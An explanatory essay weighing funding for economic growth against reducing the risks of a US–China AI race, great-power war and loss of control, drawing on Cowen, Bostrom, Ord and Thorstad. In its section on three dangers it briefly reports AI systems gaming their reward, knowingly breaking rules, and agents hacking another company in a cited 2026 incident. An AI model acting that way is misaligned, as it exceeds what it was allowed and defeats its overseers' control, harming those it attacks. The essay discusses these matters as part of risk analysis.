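# Economic growth or a safe AI transition: how to choose between raising growth and reducing the risks of an AI military race and catastrophic war

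## What is being compared

A donor with 100 million dollars to spend on the long-run future can support policies that raise economic growth, or work that makes competition over artificial intelligence (AI) between the United States and China less likely to end in disaster. Supporting growth could mean funding advocacy for faster building permits and better science funding, for example, while reducing the risks from AI competition could mean funding research on keeping AI systems under human control, or talks between experts from the two countries. Both options have serious defenders, many of whom share the goal of a good future for people not yet born. They disagree about how much more growth is possible, how dangerous AI is, and what money can do about either.

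In *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund*, Berger and Reid (2025) announced that their employer, the foundation Open Philanthropy, would commit at least $120 million over three years to speeding up growth and scientific progress and lowering the cost of living. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, listed growth in poorer countries and risks from advanced AI as separate areas of work, so it has to decide how much to give each. Governments face the same choice on a larger scale when they divide budgets and political attention between industry, research and arms control. Individuals face it too, since a young economist probably can't devote a career to both housing reform and AI policy.

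### Three kinds of growth

Catch-up growth happens when poor countries adopt techniques and institutions that rich countries already have. Poor countries still have a lot of room to grow this way, since living standards in the United States are around 50 times those of the least developed countries, according to *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023).

Frontier growth is growth in the richest economies that comes from new technology. In the United States it has run at about 2% a year for 150 years. Berger and Reid cite an estimate that new ideas account for around half of the growth in American output per person over the past half-century. Their fund aims at this kind of growth. Before its launch, the foundation had given almost $27 million to groups that campaign for more housing and over $20 million to efforts to speed up science and technology.

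Faster AI development is distinct from economic growth, although people often speak of it as growth. An AI system can improve for years before output per person rises as a result. The two could become very strongly linked if AI could do every economically valuable task better than people, a scenario considered in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025). This is a demanding version of what economists call transformative AI, which changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Output could then grow about as fast as computing power accumulates, historically 20–30% a year, because human labour would no longer limit production. The same systems could also cause human extinction if they pursued goals that conflicted with human ones.

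An argument about one of these often fails for another. Relieving severe poverty is a strong reason to want catch-up growth but a much weaker reason to want a richer California. The worry that growth brings forward dangerous inventions applies to growth at the frontier but hardly to a cheap malaria vaccine, as one participant noted in the discussion under Daniel (2021), *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA*. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster technological progress usually lowers the total risk to civilisation. But the simplest version of its result holds only when every technology that affects the risk speeds up together, so it doesn't support speeding up one technology, such as AI, while the means of controlling it arrive at the old pace.

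### Three dangers

In an AI race, rivals develop AI faster than they otherwise would because each fears the other will develop it first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) counts being overtaken, which endangers the loser, as the first danger of such a race. A race also endangers everyone because both sides may skimp on safety. A very capable system is quicker and easier to build if the developer ignores whether it is safe.

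The second danger is war between great powers, states able to use military force on a global scale. The third is loss of control, which *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) defines as AI systems acting with substantial autonomy on objectives that their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. Loss of control does not require malice or consciousness. Developers train systems by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find other ways to earn the reward. Rendall and colleagues argue that current systems already knowingly break rules to earn it, citing the investigations of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

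Each danger can make the others more likely. A race can lead to loss of control because it leaves less time for safety research, draws staff and money away from it, and brings secrecy that makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on the problem. Leaders who think that second place means subjugation may also accept risks they would otherwise refuse. A race can also lead to war. As militaries automate more of their decisions, there is less time to think in a crisis, and neither side can count the other's AI the way it counts missiles, so both may expect to win. If one country's AI began to improve itself very quickly, the other might attack before the lead became decisive. Taiwan, where a large share of the world's advanced chips are made, is the obvious place for such a crisis.

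War can in turn make loss of control more likely. A government under attack has reason to deploy an AI system it does not fully trust and to give that system powers it would withhold in peacetime. People are also slower to notice during a war that something has gone wrong. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* makes this argument for conflicts short of a great-power war, but calls it the most speculative of its three main claims because there is little history to test it on.

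The other links are also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and superintelligence still looks like science fiction to many officials. The dangers can also arise without an AI race. China and the United States could fight over Taiwan, and a careless company could lose control of a system even if it had no foreign competitor. A donor who pays for a treaty to slow the race therefore buys only partial protection against war and loss of control.

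### Growth rates and level gains

Two reforms that both "raise growth" can differ greatly in value. The growth rate is the yearly percentage rise in output per person. A level gain is a lasting rise in output by some percentage, after which growth continues at its old rate.

An economy with output per person of 100 that grows at 2% a year reaches about 724 after a century. A reform that adds a one-off 10% at the start raises that to 797, while one that permanently lifts the growth rate from 2% to 2.1% raises it to 799. After two centuries, output per person is about 5,770 with the one-off gain and about 6,380 with the higher growth rate, and the gap keeps widening. Daniel calculates that 500 years of growth at 3% rather than 2% means about 21 doublings of output instead of 14, a difference of roughly a hundredfold.

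Most reforms that a donor can pay for look like level gains. New York's planning department expects City of Yes, a zoning reform that one of the foundation's grantees helped to pass, to add 80,000 homes over 15 years. Those homes would let more people live near productive jobs, which would raise output but leave its growth rate about the same. Research policy seems more promising because new ideas drive frontier growth, but ideas may get harder to find. In models that assume they do, a single increase in the number of researchers also yields a level gain. Jones estimates that holding growth at 10% instead of 2% in such a model would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does now. Human populations cannot sustain that for long, but software that does research might.

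A level gain can also be expressed as time. An economy growing at 2% a year would have 10% more output in about five years anyway, so a 10% gain is close to a speed-up, a change that makes the same course of history happen earlier without changing the eventual outcome.

### Catastrophes and hazard rates

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of what the future could have held. Growiec and Prettner include cases in which people survive but remain permanently in a drastically worse state, unable to develop a civilisation again. A war that killed hundreds of millions of people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt, because the loss would not be permanent.

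Rebuilding after a catastrophe would not necessarily make the world safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might at first be lower than today's, but people would then have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biological hazards again, and they might not be as lucky. A war that falls short of existential catastrophe may also be a risk factor, making a later and worse disaster more likely.

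The hazard rate is the probability per year that an existential catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. If it stays at 0.1%, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 99.9% for one year and 0.999^100, or about 90%, for a century. Over a thousand years the chance falls to about 37%, which a hazard rate of 1% would reach in about a century.

For a hazard that changes over time, the chance of surviving to year T is

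S(T) = exp(−H(T)),

where H(T) is the hazard added up over all the years to T. Added up over all future time it becomes the cumulative risk. If the hazard never falls below some fixed positive number, however small, H grows without limit and catastrophe is certain in the end. A long future requires the hazard to fall towards zero, and to do so quickly enough that the total stays finite. (It matters for this whether a danger lasts as long as a technology exists or ends once the technology is established.)

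The 0.1% figure is an illustration, but it would be far too high for natural hazards alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural hazard is below one in 870,000 a year, based on the record of natural disasters and how long other mammal species typically survive. A hazard near 0.1% would therefore have to come almost entirely from human activity, which policy can change.

### Survival times value

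The simplest way to put growth and safety on one scale is to multiply two numbers:

expected value = chance of survival × value of the future if we survive.

The equation assigns existential catastrophe a value of zero. Jones uses an equation of this form to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, and *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) uses one to compare ways of improving the long-run future. Safety work mainly changes the first number in the equation, while growth work mainly changes the second.

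If the chance of survival is 90% and the value of the future, given survival, is 100, the expected value is 90. Safety work that raises the chance of survival to 91% increases the expected value to 91. To match that, growth work has to raise the value of the future, given survival, from 100 to about 101.1.

Output would have to rise by more than 1.1% to match a one-percentage-point gain in the chance of survival, because people value a year of life well above what they consume in it. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly six. On those figures, a 1% rise in consumption makes a year of life only about a sixth of 1% more valuable, so consumption would have to rise permanently by about 7% to match the gain in survival. This comparison leaves out what either gain would cost to achieve, and a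 donor with $100 million might be unable to raise humanity's chance of survival by anything like a percentage point.

The second number, the value of the future if we survive, depends on more than wealth. MacAskill supposes an 80% chance of surviving this century and a surviving future only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would then add 2% of the best feasible value (the missing 20% times 10%). Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% times the missing 90%), or 36 times as much. He attributes the gap less to a shortage of goods than to bad values, concentrated power and poor decisions about how to use new technology, and growth might do little to close it. He thinks the strongest objection to making such improvements the priority is that it is hard to find anything that works.

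Growth mainly affects the value of the future and safety work mainly affects the chance of survival, but each can affect both. Growth can lower the chance of survival if it brings dangerous technology sooner, or raise it if richer societies spend more on protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a later version of their paper, stress that stagnation is not safe once any risky technology exists. Safety work can affect the future's value because a pause in AI development might delay cures as well as dangers. MacAskill also suspects that a world that only just escaped catastrophe would be badly run afterwards.

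AI development affects both growth and risk. In one of Jones's examples, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of human extinction, a figure he admits he made up. After 40 years, there is a 67% chance that humanity has survived, in which case people are about 55 times richer. If every doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, continuing for 40 years is the best available choice. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, another common assumption in economics, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

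How the donor should use the 100 million dollars therefore depends on questions that people who accept this accounting still dispute. They disagree about whether AI will transform growth so soon that ordinary reforms hardly matter, and whether faster growth makes catastrophe more or less likely, including a third world war, which Peter Hartree asked about in reply to Daniel. They also disagree about whether the world is safer if the United States races ahead or holds back, and how much one more donor, official or researcher can change any of this.

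## The case for putting economic growth first

The best-known argument for putting growth first comes from Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. In his 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments*, he argues that societies should aim for the highest rate of economic growth they can sustain without violating human rights.

### The argument of *Stubborn Attachments*

Almost every policy makes some people better off and others worse off, and economists have no agreed way to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. In *The Case for the Longer Term* (2019), his own summary of the book, Cowen says the weighing is easy when a choice leads to a much richer society, because he thinks life there is better for virtually everyone. Nearly anyone would rather live in Denmark today than in the Denmark of 1930. If he is right, we can endorse such choices even though some people lose along the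 way.

Cowen then argues that people in the distant future count as much as people alive now, and that distance in time should matter no more than distance in space. Companies are right to discount future income, because they could invest money today and earn a return on it. But discounting wellbeing in the same way has strange results. At 5% a year, a benefit worth $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, would count for about 15 cents today if it arrived in 700 years.

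Because growth compounds, a slightly higher growth rate eventually makes a society much richer, and everyone who lives after that benefits. Cowen therefore ranks growth above most other policy goals, including redistribution that slows growth.

Cowen's idea of wealth is broader than gross domestic product (GDP) because it adds leisure and subtracts environmental damage. He values wealth for more than the happiness it brings, and says richer societies also give people more art, more discovery and kinder workplaces. He thinks rights limit what a government may do for growth, so it may not torture people even if that would make their descendants rich. He says little about which rights exist and calls them a placeholder in his argument.

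In practice, Cowen favours a largely capitalist economy in which the government supplies public goods such as environmental protection. He would also spend much less on the elderly and more on the young. In a reply to his essay, the philosopher Agnes Callard says that his conclusions are close to the status quo, and that he would presumably have explained how to sustain 4% growth if he knew. A donor who accepts the whole argument would still have to find a way to raise growth that they could fund.

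### What compounding can and cannot show

Over 100 years, growth of 1% a year multiplies output per person by 2.7, and growth of 2% multiplies it by 7.2. Over 700 years, the lower rate multiplies it by about 1,060 and the higher rate by about a million. According to Cowen, if the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, it would have ended the period about as rich as Mexico.

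To get the factor of 990, the extra percentage point of growth has to last for all 700 years. If a reform instead raises growth from 1% to 2% for 20 years, after which growth falls back to 1%, people end up about 22% richer than they would have been, and they are still 22% richer 700 years later. Most reforms that a donor can pay for seem to produce this kind of gain, called a level gain. Though far smaller than a 990-fold increase, it is a large benefit if every later generation receives it.

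There is some evidence that such gains last. In a 2018 podcast episode, *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments*, Cowen mentions a paper suggesting that how well a region was doing in the year 500 helps predict how well it is doing now. That would support the idea that head starts last, but not that growth can be made permanently faster. Cowen says the book's weakest point is the possibility that progress tends to reverse, making improvements temporary.

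### Whether rich people still gain

A million-fold rise in income would not make life a million times better. When Wiblin, then director of research at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, asked whether technology could make life a hundred or a thousand times better, Cowen doubted it and said he thought we could make life "twice as good and quite a bit longer". On that estimate, wellbeing would rise far less than wealth in the compounding example.

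Cowen points out that within any one country, richer people report being much happier than poorer people. The pattern is weaker between countries, which he partly attributes to language. Kenyans, for instance, say they are fairly satisfied with their health care, but he thinks this is because they are used to a lower standard. Surveys also leave out people who died because nobody had yet invented the medicine they needed. This is a fair point, but such deaths affect poor countries most. Hillebrandt and Halstead (2020) report in an Effective Altruism Forum essay that almost no country with income above $10,000 a head has a life expectancy below 70, while most countries below $5,000 do.

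The same essay shows life satisfaction rising steeply with income in poor countries and much less steeply in rich ones. We would see this pattern if every doubling of income added the same amount to satisfaction. Going from $60,000 to $120,000 would then add as much satisfaction as going from $2,000 to $4,000, but would take thirty times as much money.

Other things can also make up for lower income. France's GDP per person is about 60% of the American level, but its welfare per person is 92% on a measure that the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow built from consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality. Cowen could reply that his definition of wealth already includes leisure. But he also recommends growth because we can measure it and know when we are failing, which is much truer of GDP than of his broader definition.

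Cowen concedes that someone who cares only about total happiness has "good but still modest reasons" to want more wealth beyond a comfortable level, and that the strong case for growth depends on valuing other things as well. Joshua Kim, a sociologist at Dartmouth College, asks why Americans shouldn't share more of their wealth now if their grandchildren will be much richer anyway. Cowen's best answer may be that growth in rich countries helps people elsewhere, because rich countries buy poorer countries' exports and develop medicines and techniques that spread to them. This answer holds even if Americans gain little happiness from being richer, but much of the value of that growth then depends on what happens in poor countries.

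### Growth in poor countries

Hillebrandt and Halstead make a separate case for growth that does not depend on the distant future. They are writing for donors who want to help people alive today. Many of these donors prefer programmes tested in randomised controlled trials, in which researchers offer a programme to people chosen at random and compare them with people who did not get it. Such trials work well for malaria nets and cash grants but not for national policy. For example, nobody can randomise whether Indonesia adopts a better trade policy, as the magazine Persuasion points out.

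Their argument draws on the development economist Lant Pritchett, especially *Randomizing Development* (2019). For comparison, they use the Graduation approach, one of the best-tested anti-poverty programmes, which gives very poor households training, productive assets, and help with savings and health care. It raised incomes in the third year at five of the six sites where researchers tried it, and $1,000 spent produced benefits worth about $1,600. Spending $1 billion on it in Ethiopia, which has around 100 million people, would therefore produce benefits worth about $16 per person.

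Episodes of rapid national growth produce far larger gains. Hillebrandt and Halstead put the value of China's acceleration from 1977 at $14 trillion, or nearly $15,000 for each person then living there. India's accelerations, after the 1991 reforms and in 2002, added about $3.6 trillion.

To compare these totals with spending, they suppose the world has employed 40,000 economists for 50 years at $150,000 a year each, a total of $300 billion. To match the Graduation approach, the profession would have had to produce $480 billion in benefits, which it would have done if all its work had raised the chance of China's reforms by four percentage points.

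Pritchett makes a similar calculation for a single donor. He supposes that the Ford Foundation gave $36 million to ICRIER, an Indian economic research institute. If the money raised the chance of an effective institute by 50%, and the institute raised the chance of India's reforms by 10%, the expected benefit was $180 billion, or 5,000 times the cost. With more pessimistic figures of 10% and 1%, the expected benefit was still 100 times the cost.

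The answer depends almost entirely on these probabilities, which nobody has measured. If the grant had raised the chance of reform by one in a million, it would have returned a tenth of what it cost. India was also chosen from among the countries where growth took off, and a fair test would also count grants to research institutes in countries where it didn't.

The main objection is that nobody knows how to reliably start a growth episode. The economist Chris Blattman, whom Hillebrandt and Halstead quote, says the case for growth advocacy rests partly on faith because it is so hard to trace a link from a growth economist's salary to someone's better life 40 years later. Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, who helped make randomised trials standard in development economics, argue that we know very little about how to raise growth. Even Pritchett accepts that no one can rigorously show which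 actions best promote development.

Pritchett replies that China, India, Vietnam and Indonesia changed their policies partly on economists' advice and then grew much faster, while Venezuela's leaders ignored warnings and the economy collapsed. Advice has also failed. Latin America's "lost decades" and the slumps in some former Soviet countries followed reforms that economists had recommended. He argues that the gains from faster growth are so large that advice can be worth paying for even if it doesn't always work.

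He also cites evidence that growth collapses are easier to predict than accelerations. The twenty largest slowdowns cost about $35 trillion, more than the $30 trillion that the twenty largest accelerations produced. Cowen likewise thinks economists know more about which policies damage growth than which raise it. The case for funding growth work in poor countries is therefore strongest where the aim is to prevent bad policies, because a donor can do that without knowing how to repeat China's growth elsewhere.

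Hillebrandt and Halstead leave open how much good the next grant would do, as opposed to the average past one. They note that direct anti-poverty programmes explain at most 1.2% of the differences in poverty between countries once we know a country's median income. But that figure doesn't measure how much good each dollar does, because small programmes would explain little of the differences even if every dollar did a great deal of good. Their essay compares growth advocacy with anti-poverty aid, not with work to prevent a war or a loss of control over AI, so it gives a reason to switch to growth advocacy only to donors who fund anti-poverty aid, not to those who fund AI safety.

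### Stagnation as a danger

Some advocates of growth think it is also a form of protection. Cowen and Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, proposed a field called progress studies. Jon Baskin, in an interview with Cowen, describes the field as an attempt to explain economic, technological, scientific and cultural growth. Cowen had already argued in a 2011 book that the United States had reached a technological plateau.

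Cowen told Wiblin that history suggests a society that stops growing is no safer than one that keeps inventing things, since many societies collapsed because they were too poor to cope with drought or defend themselves. He expects that if the United States stopped growing, many free countries would collapse, lose their freedom or fall to a stronger power. A government with slow growth and rising debts would also have less to spend on science and defence, including defence against asteroids. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a formal model to reach a related conclusion about stagnation.

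Wiblin replied that this shows only that growth should be high enough. A country may need some growth to keep its people hopeful and its politics calm, but it does not follow that 8% growth would be safer than 4%. Cowen answered that American growth was then only 2.7%, even in a strong recovery, and nowhere near fast enough to be destabilising. That may well be right, but he did not estimate how much an extra tenth of a percentage point, the size of increase donors can hope for, would lower the chance of war.

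It also matters which country grows. Cowen counts the Soviet Union's rapid growth under Stalin as a clear benefit because it helped the Soviets defeat the Nazis. Wiblin points out that it also led to a second nuclear power and a standoff that could have ended in catastrophe. People in the late 1940s could not have known that the world would survive it.

Wiblin worried more generally that technology is improving faster than our ability to govern it. Cowen thinks the opposite. He guessed that, of roughly 4.8% annual growth in the world economy, perhaps one percentage point came from new technology and the rest from better management and institutions, along with more people and capital. This is somewhat reassuring about catch-up growth but less so about frontier growth, because new weapons come from new technology, which is also the source of growth that progress studies most wants to increase.

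### How long a future the argument needs

Cowen told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Tyler Cowen – The Great Reset* (2020), that his argument for putting growth first requires a time horizon that is neither too short nor too long.

If civilisation had only ten years left, raising growth from 1% to 2% would make people about 10% richer by the end, and then the benefit would stop. A very long horizon also weakens the case for growth, even though the compounding example favours growth more with every century, because growth probably cannot continue for ever. Once a society has got as much out of wealth as it can, the only lasting effect of having grown faster is that it reached that point earlier. Extinction takes away all the years that would have followed, so the loss is greater the longer the future could have been. Cowen grants, in a seminar that the Foresight Institute summarised, that existential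 risk far outweighs growth over extremely long periods.

Cowen's guess, apparently made in a lecture at Stanford, is that humanity has another 700 or 800 years. When Patel asked about it, Cowen said he had seen the figure quoted on Twitter but didn't really remember saying it. He called it half joking and half serious, but he did not take it back, and he gave war as the reason. The chance of a major war in any one year is small, but over enough years he expects one to happen. He suspects that great wars are becoming rarer but worse, and he asks what will happen when a nuclear weapon costs $50,000. Such a war might end civilisation as we know it without killing everyone.

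This guess is hard to reconcile with what he told Wiblin in 2018, when he put the chance of a collapse into violent poverty within 1,000 years at 10% or more. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over 1,000 years means an average wait of about 9,500 years. An average wait of 750 years would mean roughly a 74% chance of collapse within 1,000 years. Because he said "or more", the two estimates could be closer than these figures suggest, but a time horizon that could be wrong by a factor of ten is a weak basis for choosing growth over safety.

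Thinking that a long future is unlikely is also not enough to satisfy Cowen's condition. In *The Moral Foundations of Progress* (2021), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, Cowen praised a review of his book by the blog Applied Divinity Studies and quoted its argument on this point. Suppose we are 99% sure that humanity will last 1,000 years and give a 1% chance to a million. The million-year future still accounts for about 91% of the expected years. The moderate horizon can therefore decide the matter only if we leave the long one out altogether.

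Cowen more or less does this. He doubts that people will ever settle other solar systems, and he compares arguments based on how large the future could be to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward overrides every ordinary concern. He told Patel that we need an ethics that works for humans on Earth, but admitted that he was relying on intuition.

Another of his intuitions favours safety. In *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility* (2019), he says he would refuse a bet with a 51% chance of doubling everything in the galaxy and a 49% chance of losing it all. He would refuse even though the bet raises expected value by 2%, because he puts special weight on the costs of extinction. He acknowledges there that he does not explain in his book what to do when growth and safety conflict, but he thinks this is rare in practice because better institutions usually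 promote both.

Wiblin raised almost exactly the donor's choice with Cowen. He said he would nearly always recommend working on preventing nuclear war or a war between the United States and China over working on growth, because far fewer people work on preventing war. Cowen agreed that people should work on reducing the risk of nuclear war, which he called "always the number one issue", but he doubted that most people could do anything useful about it, whereas plenty of them could do something for growth. He said he would be keen to fund good ways of lowering the risk if someone showed him any. His case for growth is therefore weaker for a donor who can find good projects for preventing war.

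## The case for putting survival first

Cowen concedes that over extremely long periods the danger of extinction matters far more than growth, but he doubts that we should plan for such periods. Many philosophers who write about the long-run future think we should, so they consider whether humanity survives much more important than how soon it becomes rich.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

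*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with a seemingly powerful argument for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could one day live around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean losing more than ten trillion possible lives. If computers ran simulated minds there instead, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second. The title refers to this loss from delay, although later writers often use the phrase for the loss from extinction, as a wiki entry on *astronomical waste* explains.

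Anyone who wants as many good lives as possible therefore seems to have an overwhelming reason to speed up technology and the economic growth that supports it. Bostrom accepts the size of the loss from delay but concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing we do now is likely to change the date of settlement by more than years or decades, whereas extinction would prevent settlement altogether. He calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

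The figure follows if the settled future would last a billion years, because an extra 1% chance of getting it is then worth 10 million years. On the same assumption, a ten-year delay is only as bad as a one-in-100-million rise in the risk of extinction.

The argument works on any view, utilitarian or not, in which good lives add up and a life counts equally whenever it is lived. It is much weaker on a "person-affecting" view, which says that our duties are mainly to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do, and that extinction does no wrong to people who are never born. When Bostrom wrote, extinction would have cut about 40 years from each of some six billion lives. He compares that loss to those from poverty and disease, and says that someone with this view should see extinction as a very important problem but not the only one.

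Speed also matters more on this view. People alive today can benefit from a cure for ageing only if it arrives before they die, so they have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

### Speed-ups and changes of trajectory

In his 2013 doctoral thesis at Rutgers University, the philosopher Nick Beckstead distinguished speed-ups, which make progress happen sooner, from trajectory changes, which alter the long-term course of history. If a vaccine arrives in 2030 instead of 2035, it saves people who would have died in those five years, but people in 2100 would have it either way. Preventing extinction in 2030 affects every year that follows. Improving a society's values would also be a trajectory change if those values were about to become permanent.

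It can be hard to tell whether a reform achieves a permanent gain or only brings one forward. A scientific discovery looks permanent, but usually somebody else would have made it later. Toby Ord points out in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that people invented farming independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably only brought it forward. Preventing extinction is different, because nobody would be left to reverse an extinction.

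A speed-up can still do lasting good. If life keeps improving, bringing all progress forward by a year makes most later years better. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Ord argues that whether this raises the total value of humanity's future depends on how that future ends.

Suppose humanity has four periods left, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 10. A speed-up of one period skips the first. If the end comes on a fixed date, perhaps because of an asteroid, there is now time for a fifth period worth 5, and the total rises to 14. But if the end comes from something people invent, it may arrive one period earlier, and the total then falls slightly, to 2 + 3 + 4, or 9.

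If humanity's end date is fixed, a one-year speed-up replaces a year like the present one with another year like those at the end. If the speed-up also makes the end come a year sooner, humanity loses a year like the present one. Nobody knows which is more likely, but the possible gain may be much larger than the possible loss. If the final years would be ten times as good as today's, the first case gains the value of nine present-day years and the second loses the value of one, so a 10% chance of the first exactly offsets a 90% chance of the second.

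Ord's argument applies only to speeding up everything together, and progress may still be better than stagnation. Speeding up vaccines relative to bioweapons might postpone humanity's end. Moving faster could also help if, as in some economic models, risk first rises and then falls as technology advances.

### The break-even

To see how small a reduction in risk can be and still beat a speed-up, take the case that favours speed, in which the end date is fixed. Suppose that humanity will reach a plateau of N equally good years if it survives. Getting there one year earlier adds at most one of those years. Raising the chance of survival by p adds p × N of them on average. The two are equal when

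p × N = 1, or p = 1/N.

Strictly, p is a relative rise in the chance of survival, because people enjoy the extra year only if they survive. If the chance of survival is 90%, the break-even is 0.9/N, which makes little difference here.

| Length of the plateau | Rise in survival worth a one-year speed-up | Rise in survival worth a one-day speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 700 years | 0.14 percentage points | 1 in 256,000 |
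| 1 million years | 1 in a million | 1 in 365 million |
| 1 billion years | 1 in a billion | 1 in 365 billion |

Ord uses the million-year case because a typical species lasts about that long. The 700-year case is close to Cowen's guess about how long civilisation will last. Uncertainty about whether the future will be short or long favours safety, because the comparison depends on the average length. The review that Cowen praised gives odds of 99% for 1,000 years and 1% for a million. The average is then almost 11,000 years, so the break-even for a one-year speed-up is about one in 11,000.

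Ord thinks speeding up progress by one year might take the equivalent of everyone alive working on it for a year, and that even unusually effective projects would bring progress forward by days. At 2% annual growth, a reform that permanently raised world output by 0.1% would bring progress forward by about 18 days. With a 700-year future, that would be as valuable as raising the chance of survival by about one in 14,000.

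He also thinks that a one-in-a-million improvement in survival is much easier to achieve than a one-year speed-up. This is a judgement, since nobody has measured what either would cost. If the future could last a million years, safety would still be the better choice even if he were wrong by a large factor. On a 700-year horizon, the two options would be close, and the answer would depend on which projects the donor can find.

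### Growth without a ceiling

The break-even above assumes that life eventually stops getting better. If output instead grows by the same percentage every year forever, and the value of each year rises in proportion to output, then a permanent 1% increase in the level of output makes every future year 1% better. This raises expected value as much as a 1% relative increase in the chance of survival. If the chance of survival is 80%, the extra output is worth as much as raising that chance to 80.8%.

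If growth continues at 2% a year for as long as humanity survives, a one-year speed-up is worth as much as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81.6%, whether humanity lasts a thousand years or a billion. Someone who expects such growth could therefore care about the distant future and still put economic growth first.

This exception holds only if value grows exponentially, not just output. If each doubling of output adds the same amount of value, value rises in a straight line. Over a very long future, the final year is then about twice as good as the average one, and the break-even for a one-year speed-up is about 2/N. Ord suggests that value might instead grow with the cube of time, as it could if people spread through space in every direction. The break-even would then be about 4/N, or four in a million for a million-year future, which still leaves safety far ahead.

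Endless exponential growth also leads to absurd incomes. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, calculates that income per person starting at $12,000 and growing by 2.1% a year would pass 10^100 dollars within 11,000 years. Growth over Cowen's 700 years would lead to far less absurd incomes, but Cowen doubts that wellbeing would rise in proportion to wealth.

### If the danger never passes

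Bostrom's calculation assumes that if humanity survives the present danger, it will have a very long future. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this fits badly with the belief that existential risk is high. People who hold that belief usually blame powerful new technology, and later centuries will have even more powerful technology.

The simplest model in *High risk, low reward*, which he takes from Ord, gives every century the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then

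V = v(1 − r)/r.

With a 20% risk in every century, the future is worth 4 centuries. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it from 80% to 90%, but later centuries stay as dangerous as before, so the value of the future rises only to 4.5 centuries. With a 2% risk, the same halving raises the value from 49 centuries to 49.5. The gain is half a century in both cases, and even removing this century's risk entirely would gain only one century.

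A donor is more likely to lower the risk by a small amount than by half, which makes a high background risk even more discouraging. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 50 years if the background risk is 0.2% a century, but only half a year if it is 20%. At 20%, a one-year speed-up could be worth as much as a cut of 0.2 percentage points, which is close to the break-even on Cowen's horizon.

Thorstad uses the model to question whether reducing existential risk matters overwhelmingly more than helping people now. Lowering the risk by one in a trillion would be worth a trillionth of a century, or a hundredth of one life if ten billion people live in that century. Lifting several people out of poverty might well do more good.

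He then looks for changes to the model that would restore the larger claim. If the value of each century grows with the square of its number, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth 4.5 present-day centuries. Halving the risk in every century for ever raises the value of the future from four centuries to nine. Both gains are useful but far from astronomical.

The value of reducing risk is much larger again if we are living in a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which risk falls to a low level. The table shows the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, if the risk otherwise stays at 20% until that period ends.

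| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

*High risk, low reward* compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, they should do almost anything to survive it. But if it lasts all year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do on the first day, and should probably try to enjoy the time they have.

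Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall fast enough. China and India each already have more than 15% of the world's population, so even if humanity became wiser and more united, the number of people their governments care about would grow less than sevenfold. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural existential risks this century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all existential risks. An engineered pandemic or a hostile AI could probably reach Mars too. Thorstad takes more seriously the idea that richer societies will spend more on safety, but he doubts that they will spend enough.

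He mentions another possible reason in a footnote, that very capable AI might help humanity manage all the other dangers, but says the subject is too large for the paper. A commenter called Larks objected to this omission in the discussion under Harris (2023), *Summary*, a short account of the paper, because Larks thinks AI is the main reason people expect the risk to fall.

Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked what could keep the risk at 10% a century for ever. A civilisation that had developed almost every possible technology would face few surprises and could build defences against the threats it knew about. Dai guessed there was a 20% chance of some threat with no defence, or none that anyone would pay for. A third commenter, titotal, responding to a similar claim, said that expecting AI to remove nearly all risk for the rest of time seemed like wishful thinking.

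We can put a lot of weight on survival without settling whether the risk will fall. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it stays at 20% a century forever, and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.01% a century after two centuries. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% would still be worth about 16 centuries in expectation, almost all of it from the case where the risk falls. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years.

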